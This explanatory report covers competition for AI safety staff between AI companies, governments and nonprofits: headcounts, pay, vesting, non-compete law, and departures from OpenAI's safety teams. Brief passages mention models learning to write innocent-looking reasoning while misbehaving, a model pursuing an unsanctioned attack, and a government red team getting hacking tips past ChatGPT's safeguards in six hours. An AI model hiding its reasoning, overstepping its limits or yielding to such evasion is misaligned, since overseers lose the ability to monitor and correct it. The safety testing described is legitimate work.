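# Political Pressure on AI Safety Researchers and the Competition for Safety Staff Between AI Companies and Governments

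## Who does AI safety work and who employs them

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing a system or from a system acting against its developers' intentions. Its specialists work for the companies that build the most capable models, government bodies that test those models, nonprofit organisations and universities. These employers compete for the same people because there are few specialists and their skills transfer easily. The competition matters beyond the job market because the people who know most about the risks of AI often rely for their income on a company or government that their findings may embarrass.

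"AI company" here means a firm that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. "Safety staff" means people whose job is to find, measure or reduce the serious risks of AI systems. The definition depends on a person's job, not their opinions, so an engineer who trains models and later resigns with a public warning about them does not count, even if the warning is well founded.

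### What safety staff do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to notice when they do not. One task is to keep the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out and people can inspect, useful as evidence of what a model is doing. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore tries to keep its training process from grading chains of thought. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, OpenAI said it had found that it accidentally graded some chains of thought in models it had already released. It said it repaired the parts of the reward process responsible, checked whether the reasoning had become harder to monitor, and found no clear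 evidence that it had.

Dangerous-capability testing measures how much a model could help someone do harm. The same survey gives the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and train it further for a harmful purpose. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI's researchers gave the model extra training on biological and cyber tasks. For GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, the company skipped that step and tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing. Other tests study people using the models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

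Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help that it is able to give. Testers usually check them by trying to get past them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a "red team", a group that simulates attacks, at Britain's AI Security Institute. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot. It passed the results to OpenAI, which tries to fix such faults and reports back.

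Preparedness work at AI companies covers the rules and rehearsals for responding when a model turns out to be dangerous. For example, engineers must be able to carry out a rollback, which means replacing a model that millions of people are using with an earlier version, everywhere, within hours. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had tested this, held a live drill in the past year, and named an incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster. Z.ai, a Chinese company, ticked every item. OpenAI answered in its own words and cited its 2025 withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

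Someone who can break a chatbot's safeguards for the British government could do much the same work for the chatbot's developer or for a nonprofit under contract.

### How many people do this work

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The most recent worldwide figure is from February 2026, when *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the British career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put the number focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand people". Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, has said in an undated comment that he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone, the risk that systems pursue goals nobody intended. He based this on his knowledge of organisations in the field, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that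 were still unpublished. The published figure is best read as an informed judgement of the order of magnitude.

The field has very probably grown, but comparing this estimate with an older one would not give a reliable growth rate. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 full-time equivalents, up from an earlier estimate of 300, but counted only people working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe. That is a narrower group than people working on AI's most important challenges, so some of the apparent growth must come from the wider definition. All three estimates also come from 80,000 Hours or its co-founder, so they are not independent.

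*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (18 March 2026), gives what Olson called a rough estimate of the companies' safety staff. Mint carries the full text, including the method, as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give staff numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3.4 per cent, and attributed 119 of them to Anthropic.

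The number could be too high or too low. It may be too high because Glass.ai counted temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting faults), and included work on chatbots' effects on users' mental health as well as work on alignment and security. It may be too low because a search of public profiles misses anyone whose profile is vague or absent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that all its key teams did safety work, so a count of safety roles "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. That may well be true, but the three companies again declined to supply their own figures, and Mint reports no reply from xAI.

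The Glass.ai count also omits Meta, every Chinese company, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. These omissions are large, since the UK AI Security Institute alone reports more than 100 technical staff, not far below the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic. As of early 2026, the most defensible worldwide estimate remains "a few thousand", and Glass.ai's figure of 373 is a rough count of one part of that total.

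Staff numbers are small enough that individual moves matter. An institute with 100 technical staff loses a tenth of its capacity if ten leave. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety and alignment work. By its account, few organisations outside a handful of AI companies and academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work quickly, and training programmes such as MATS, which has supported several hundred scholars since 2021, are small relative to the need. The paper takes this shortage as its starting point and examines whether IT consulting firms could supply more people.

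### The employers and what they can offer

Government testing institutes evaluate advanced AI models but do not license or ban them. Britain's began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute has said that the new name reflects "a clearer, more focused remit". It has continued to support alignment research, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects.

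The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Under their original names, the two bodies jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI here refers to the body under all three names.

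The nonprofits that matter most for hiring are research organisations. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Redwood Research studies how a developer could keep control of a model that was working against it. Both depend on their reputations, outside funding, and access granted by the companies they study.

AI companies have a pay advantage that governments and nonprofits cannot match, because they can offer shares that may multiply in value. A government can only adjust salaries, as UK AISI does by adding a "technical talent allowance" to civil-service base pay. A nonprofit can raise salaries as far as its donors allow.

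Companies also have an advantage in computing power and access to unreleased models, though a less complete one. Their researchers can study a model while it is still in training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Careers* page offers "ample compute" and pre-release access to models from several companies. No single company can match that breadth, since its staff rarely see a rival's unreleased work. However, an institute without power to license models relies largely on the companies' cooperation. Nonprofits are in a still weaker position. The Associated Press notes that the largest companies have been promoting independent evaluators while remaining free to limit their access or stop using them.

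Researchers' freedom to publish depends only loosely on whether their employer is public or private. Companies publish a good deal of safety research, but they choose what to release and typically withhold how they develop their models and what data they use. The UK AI Security Institute promises recruits chances to publish and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". It was still publishing in late October 2026, when it posted an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped releasing its research by early November. A researcher who joins a government in order to speak freely therefore depends on that government continuing to allow it. Nonprofit researchers decide for themselves what to publish, within any confidentiality terms they accepted in return for access.

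Above all, the government institutes can offer staff a position close to public authority. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Safety staff at a company are closer to the most important decision, whether to release a model, but they do not necessarily control it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

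Some people accept a smaller salary to work for government. The Star reports that Xander Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

### Vesting and non-disparagement agreements

AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them on a set schedule. A typical American schedule lasts four years. No shares vest until the end of the first year, when a quarter do, and the rest vest in regular instalments after that. Employees who leave early normally lose their unvested shares.

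A researcher who receives a share grant worth $1 million and leaves after two years, with half of it vested, gives up shares originally worth $500,000. If the company has tripled in value, she gives up $1.5 million. This loss can weigh on her decision even if nobody threatens her. A rival company can compensate her with its own shares, but a testing institute cannot. Even after all her shares vest, she may still depend on the company. If it is private, she cannot sell them on a stock exchange and may have to wait for a sale that the company organises on its own terms.

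A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the employer. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects information, it may forbid repeating an unflattering fact that is already public, depending on its wording. A company may ask an employee to sign one at hiring, when settling a dispute, or at departure as a condition of receiving severance pay or rights over shares.

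Non-disparagement agreements can weaken whistleblowing protections. The Future of Life Institute scored Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but judged that the company weakened it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. These agreements also make it hard to interpret former employees' silence, since outsiders often cannot tell whether the employees have no complaints or are not allowed to voice them.

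### Three kinds of pressure

Pressure on AI researchers varies with who applies it and what the researcher could lose.

An employer can put pressure on its staff because it controls their promotions, projects and computing budget, and can dismiss them, in which case they lose their unvested shares. Contracts extend some of this influence after they leave. Staff are protected mainly by employment law and whistleblower protection, but how well depends largely on whether the law covers warnings about a risk when the company has broken no rule.

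A government that runs a testing institute employs its staff, but it can also influence their work without touching anyone's contract. It can change the institute's budget, leadership, reporting lines or permission to publish. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Associated Press reported critics' fears that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but it reported no instance of an altered finding. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

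Politicians and litigants can also put pressure on people who do not work for them. A legislative committee can demand a nonprofit's correspondence, an official can cancel a university's grant, and an AI company can subpoena a critic. The targets face legal bills, lost funding and lost time, rather than the loss of company shares or a government job. A group of ten people will find these losses much harder to absorb than a large company would. They can defend themselves with free-speech law and court procedure, but employment law gives them little help.

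Governments also put pressure on AI companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, within days of the model's public release. Such an order targets the company, and it counts as pressure on safety staff only if there is evidence that it changed what they could study or say.

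## How AI companies hire safety staff from one another

On 3 February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Most of the well-known moves between the two companies had been from OpenAI to Anthropic, beginning with the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Scandinaro's hiring is unusually well documented because OpenAI had advertised the post and its pay.

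### The vacancy, the approach and the offer

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the year after it reassigned an earlier holder of the job, Aleksander Madry. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives the pay as $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) describes that figure as the top of the range for base pay. Altman promoted the vacancy on X. He warned that the job would be stressful and said its concerns included cybersecurity, biological capabilities and the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

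Companies also approach people directly. In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Former colleagues also influence candidates, because they can tell them what working for a rival is like. American competition law limits what companies can do to stop rivals from recruiting their staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to cold-call one another's employees.

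An offer usually combines a salary with shares, and companies differ in how much they will negotiate. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level that determines pay. Entrepreneur's *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company does not negotiate levels and will not match outside offers. Meta has negotiated pay individually. Its signing bonuses reached $100 million, according to *L'introduction en bourse d'Anthropic ferait de nombreux employés des millionnaires*, a French report on Anthropic's stock market listing, and in August 2025 OpenAI responded with a $1.5 million bonus to keep its AI specialists.

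Those sums went to people who build models, so they are a poor guide to what safety staff earn. The preparedness post provides one public figure for senior safety pay, and it was not exceptional for the industry. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers in autumn 2026. At this level, shares usually matter more than salary.

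### What a leaver forfeits

Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $960,000 that vest on the usual four-year schedule, in equal monthly instalments after the first year.

| Leaves after | Share of grant vested | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0% | $0 | $960,000 |
| 12 months | 25% | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| 30 months | 62.5% | $600,000 | $360,000 |
| 48 months | 100% | $960,000 | $0 |

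A researcher in her eleventh month has a strong reason to stay until the one-year threshold, because she gains $240,000 by reaching it. Each month after that adds $20,000, or $200,000 if the share price has risen tenfold since the grant.

When a safety researcher moves to a rival company, the shares it grants to replace those she gives up normally have their own vesting schedule. Unless the rival waives the initial waiting period, she waits another year before any of the new shares vest. If the rival's shares then do badly, she has exchanged a known gain for a smaller one.

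Many employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed when the company grants the options. Someone who leaves with vested options commonly has only a few months to buy the shares, and may have to pay for them and the tax before she can sell any. Leaving a private company can therefore be expensive even for someone who forfeits little unvested equity.

### What share sales and Anthropic's flotation change

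Companies can ease this problem by arranging share sales before they go public. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares held by people with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. People who had left Anthropic could also take part.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial offering at $83 a share. By then, some employees stood to lose a very large sum if they left. In *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, Weinberg cites a New York Times analysis of the company's prospectus, which found that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average hold about $66 million of stock once it had all vested.

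If the illustrative schedule above applied to that average, an employee with a grant from May 2024 would have reached month 30 in November 2026. About $41 million of the stock would have vested, and leaving would have meant giving up nearly $25 million, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The amount given up would be around 45 times the top base salary for OpenAI's preparedness post.

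International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that, across Anthropic, staff options carried $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion or so depended largely on people staying. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that Anthropic's turnover was very low and that the prospect of missing these gains had kept people from leaving, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). This is a trader's impression and he did not measure why people stayed, but the sums make it plausible.

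The IPO makes vested shares much easier to sell. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes results early in 2027. Most must then use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often by at least 60 days. The staged restrictions also cover former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so people do not appear to need to keep their jobs to sell vested shares. The seven founders face longer restrictions.

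If the 10 per cent limit applies to vested shares, the employee in the example could have sold about $4.1 million of stock on the first day. She would still lose her unvested shares by resigning, but she could afford to take a government salary, work for a nonprofit or stop working. She would also have less financial reason to join another company. The flotation may therefore help people leave the industry more than it helps rivals recruit them.

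Nobody joining Anthropic now can reasonably expect to repeat the gains of 2024, since another 66-fold rise from the $1.5 trillion valuation at flotation would make the company worth about $99 trillion. The shares can also fall. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, but that by 28 November its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. OpenAI's recruits still cannot sell their shares on an exchange, because the company plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

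Two weeks of trading is too short a time to show whether more of Anthropic's safety staff will leave. The results early in 2027 will be a better test, because employees will then be able to sell a much larger part of their holdings.

### What a leaver may take along

In many places, an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most such agreements under Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which covers any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. The rule reflects a policy choice to put people's freedom to use their skills, and employers' freedom to compete for them, above an employer's wish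 to keep a trained worker away from rivals.

California's Supreme Court confirmed in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, that the state's ban on non-compete agreements covers even narrow restraints on former employees. Since January 2024, another statute has made these agreements unenforceable in California regardless of where and when people signed them, and has allowed workers to sue employers who try to enforce them. A safety researcher can therefore usually resign from Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. English courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests, so a researcher in London may have to wait months before starting at a rival.

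Employees who change jobs may not take their former employer's trade secrets with them. Under California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. At an AI company, this could cover model weights, training methods, or the unpublished results of a safety test. The employer can seek damages and a court order against the use of the secret, and deliberate theft can be a crime. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, left Google's self-driving car project to start a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret by taking an internal Google document. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

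People who leave every file behind can still misuse secrets they have memorised, but the old employer needs more than a suspicion of misuse. Courts in some American states will restrict a move if they think the new job would inevitably lead the person to use the old employer's secrets, but a California appeal court rejected that approach in 2002.

A person in Scandinaro's position may use general skill, published research and learned judgment about which dangers deserve attention, but may not take Anthropic's private test questions or its unpublished findings about a particular model. Neither statute has an exception for a rival that would use the secret to make its own models safer. Employees who change companies can therefore bring some useful safety knowledge with them, but the rest stays with its owner unless the owner chooses to publish it.

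### The main moves and the reasons people gave

In the best-known departure, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. The following year, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Several former employees, whom Nolan does not name, said the group thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei contributed. Each founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion, though nobody could have counted on that when the company had a safety team but no product.

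Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning future, more capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. He wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. His statement was unusually direct for a senior safety researcher, though it gives only his side of the dispute.

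John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over leadership of its alignment work after Leike left, gave a quite different account of his own departure. When he moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied leaving because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. After only about six months at Anthropic, he joined Thinking Machines Lab, a new company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. On the standard vesting schedule he would have forfeited his whole Anthropic grant, though a senior position at a young company can come with valuable shares.

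Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. In three years at OpenAI, she founded a research team called Model Policy and, in her last year, led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependency or signs of mental illness. She joined Anthropic's alignment team and reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

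Her reasons are less clear than Leike's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists her among several people who left as OpenAI shifted resources towards ChatGPT. The article draws on the Financial Times's interviews with unnamed current and former employees. It links "several" of those departures to disagreements over resources and research priorities, but does not say that hers was one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the wider complaint about resources, saying that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

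The next month, Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. In his public statement, he warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time to prepare for them. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would work together on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The job came with a large salary as well as the promise of company-wide influence. Those remarks don't show which mattered more to Scandinaro, or whether he was dissatisfied at Anthropic.

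Days later Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, also resigned. He planned to study poetry, so a count of moves between rivals would not include him. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that he wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most".

### Which way people move

The most widely quoted figures on movement between AI companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the firm's May 2025 estimates of how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at each company after two years. Mint reports SignalFire's August 2025 estimates of hiring and losses.

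| Company | Staff remaining after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google | 78% (Google DeepMind only) | 1.17 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For moves between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. Any fast-growing company would show some of this imbalance, because it hires many people and has few long-serving employees to lose. SignalFire's researchers similarly expected Google DeepMind's larger and longer-established staff to be ready to move, but still found the size of the difference striking.

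The figures cover engineers or employees in general, so they are of very little use for studying safety staff. Glass.ai's search of public profiles, described earlier, classed about 3.4 per cent of the staff at four AI companies as doing safety work. If that proportion held among the people SignalFire tracked, a company could lose every safety specialist and its retention rate would fall by only 3.4 percentage points. SignalFire's figures also predate Scandinaro's move and the flotation, and SignalFire itself invests in technology companies.

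Direct evidence about safety staff consists mostly of named cases, and most of these are moves to Anthropic. When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July 2026, Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. But journalists report the departures of senior people far more often than those of junior researchers, and a few prominent cases cannot establish how often safety staff move between companies.

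### Pay, mission, computing power and trust

Distrust of OpenAI's leadership is the best-supported reason for the departures that created Anthropic, and Leike gave a similar reason for leaving OpenAI. Pay may also have mattered in both cases, but these people left a successful company and openly disagreed with how its leaders handled safety. Those who founded Anthropic also left for a company that might easily have failed.

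Pay is more useful for explaining why people stay. In July 2025 Amodei said that some Anthropic employees had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely commitment to the company's mission. He had an interest in that explanation. Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, and it later went public at roughly nine times that. Employees who stayed out of conviction and those who stayed because they expected the shares to rise would have made the same ninefold gain, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Meta's two known recruits from Anthropic by August 2025, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had both worked at Meta before, so familiarity may have mattered as well as money.

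Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when rival pay packages are not hugely different. His point applies better to moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, which can both offer high salaries and valuable shares, than to moves where only one employer's shares have risen 66-fold.

Anthropic's managers seem not to take conviction for granted. They have asked job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. According to Fore, one candidate said he had answered that he would not be happy. The question is a weak test, since anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer, but it shows that the company sees its wealth as a recruitment risk. A reputation for safety also attracts people who do other work. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns,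 makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Jacob Coxon, who trained models, joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2026 partly because of that reputation and resigned in September.

Safety researchers need computing power to run large experiments, and a shortage can also make them distrust a company's leaders. Leike treated the shortage on his team as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders really valued. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that AI researchers in general say they want computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some also want to earn as much as they can soon, because they expect AI systems to take over part of their work and reduce their bargaining power.

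The statements people publish when they change jobs are imperfect evidence for all of this. Few would announce that they had moved for the money, and many still have shares in the company they are leaving or need to get on with the one they are joining. When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the text to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

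## What staff moves do to safety work inside companies

Scandinaro, a safety specialist, left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Whether the move helped safety work overall depends on whom OpenAI would otherwise have hired and how well Anthropic replaced him.

### The net effect of a move

The net effect of a move is the gain at the new employer minus the loss at the old one. The new employer gains the difference between what the recruit does and what the next-best candidate would have done in the same post. The old employer loses the difference between what she would have done had she stayed and what her replacement does, plus any work by colleagues that stalls without her.

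Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful safety work a year, or 20 over two years. In the first case, a rival company offers her far more computing power, so she would do 36 units there in two years, while the rival's second-choice candidate would do 24. Her old company leaves her post empty for six months, then hires someone who does 8 units a year. In the second case, the rival already has a strong team, and she would do only slightly more there than the second-choice candidate. Her old company takes a year to find someone who does 6 units a year, and her former colleagues shelve a project worth 4 units that relied on her.

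| Units of safety work over two years | Helpful move | Harmful move |
|---|---|---|
| Her work at the new employer | 36 | 30 |
| Runner-up's work in the same post | 24 | 26 |
| **Gain at the new employer** | **12** | **4** |
| Her work if she had stayed | 20 | 20 |
| Her replacement's work | 12 | 6 |
| Colleagues' stalled work | 0 | 4 |
| **Loss at the old employer** | **8** | **18** |
| **Net effect** | **+4** | **−14** |

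These sums assume that the runner-up and the replacement would otherwise do no safety work, but in such a small field both may well have safety jobs already. Suppose the replacement in the helpful case leaves a testing institute, where she would have done 9 units in the same period, and the institute cannot fill her post. The net effect then falls from +4 to −5. If the institute instead recruits from another safety employer, the loss moves to that employer, and so on until one hires from outside the field. Any safety work the runner-up does elsewhere adds to the net effect.

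The same safety work may also be more valuable at one company than at another. The first competent safety researcher at a company can catch dangers that colleagues would already have dealt with by the time the hundredth joined. Anthropic has a large safety staff, while xAI may have no real safety team. A researcher who moved from Anthropic to xAI might therefore do more good, even with worse support, provided that xAI's managers listened to her.

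Nobody appears to have published an account of how a real staff move affected safety work inside a company. The best evidence on parts of this question comes from OpenAI, which has broken up or reorganised several teams since 2024.

### Superalignment and the 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

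Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that share. His sources were half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who feared losing their jobs or vested shares. They said the team's regular allocation was far smaller, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

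The pledge was so vague that a breach would have been hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still kept the pledge. Even on the most generous reading, the pledge was for a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If that capacity later quadrupled, a fifth of the original amount would be only 5 per cent of the new total.

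OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams to contribute, so the commitment could outlast the Superalignment team. In the summer of 2024 Altman restated it on X as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This purpose is much broader, since it could include work on the safety of existing products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check whether it met either version of the commitment.

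The shortage of computing power slowed research, though it is hard to tell how much. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, as a small-scale way to study how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves. GPT-4 often outperformed the weaker model, but the method worked less well on the kind of preference data used to train ChatGPT. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked more ambitious ideas, but no public list of them exists.

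Kahn's sources also said the team began losing influence well before the resignations. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman was reinstated. Several sources said he was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and that the shortage grew worse without him. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts may be true. Headcount would not have shown the change, because Sutskever remained on the staff until May 2024, and an equally good scientist hired in his place would not have had his standing as a co-founder.

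OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would merge the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's public criticism by thanking him and promising to raise the standard of safety work as models improved. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical methods for controlling future ones. OpenAI thus kept most of the people for the time being, but no longer had a separate team with its own leaders and a four-year goal.

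### What Leike took to Anthropic

When Leike joined Anthropic, he announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, all of which had been part of the Superalignment programme. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge work they cannot easily check themselves. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the subject of the GPT-4 experiment, and automated alignment research would have AI systems do some of the researchers' work.

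Leike could do this lawfully because OpenAI had published the plan and the main experiment, so the research continued with Anthropic's computing power. His move resembles the helpful case in the table if Anthropic gave him resources that OpenAI had refused, but neither company has published the figures needed to confirm this.

The moves look worse for OpenAI, because Leike's successor, John Schulman, also left for Anthropic after less than three months. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) named Schulman and seven other researchers among the departures. That October Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August. This figure does not account for hiring, so it overstates the fall in headcount if OpenAI filled any of the posts in the same period.

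Researchers who leave take some knowledge that was never written down, such as why a team abandoned an experiment or which test results deserve suspicion. The old employer keeps the records but may lose the only person who can interpret them. Such losses can take a long time to show, and publication counts can hide them because papers may come out after their authors have left. In June 2024, weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI published a paper on finding human-readable concepts inside GPT-4 that listed both as authors.

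### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. According to Quartz, the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for such systems. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do policy research at a nonprofit, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

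OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to work outside the industry. Part of the team's work moved intact when its economic researchers went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The company assigned the other members to different teams. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked on dangerous-capability testing, the governance of AI agents and the possible sentience of AI systems, resigned about a month later. She told colleagues she could not see a place to continue that kind of work at the company. Her account is good evidence that the reassignments did not preserve all of the team's work.

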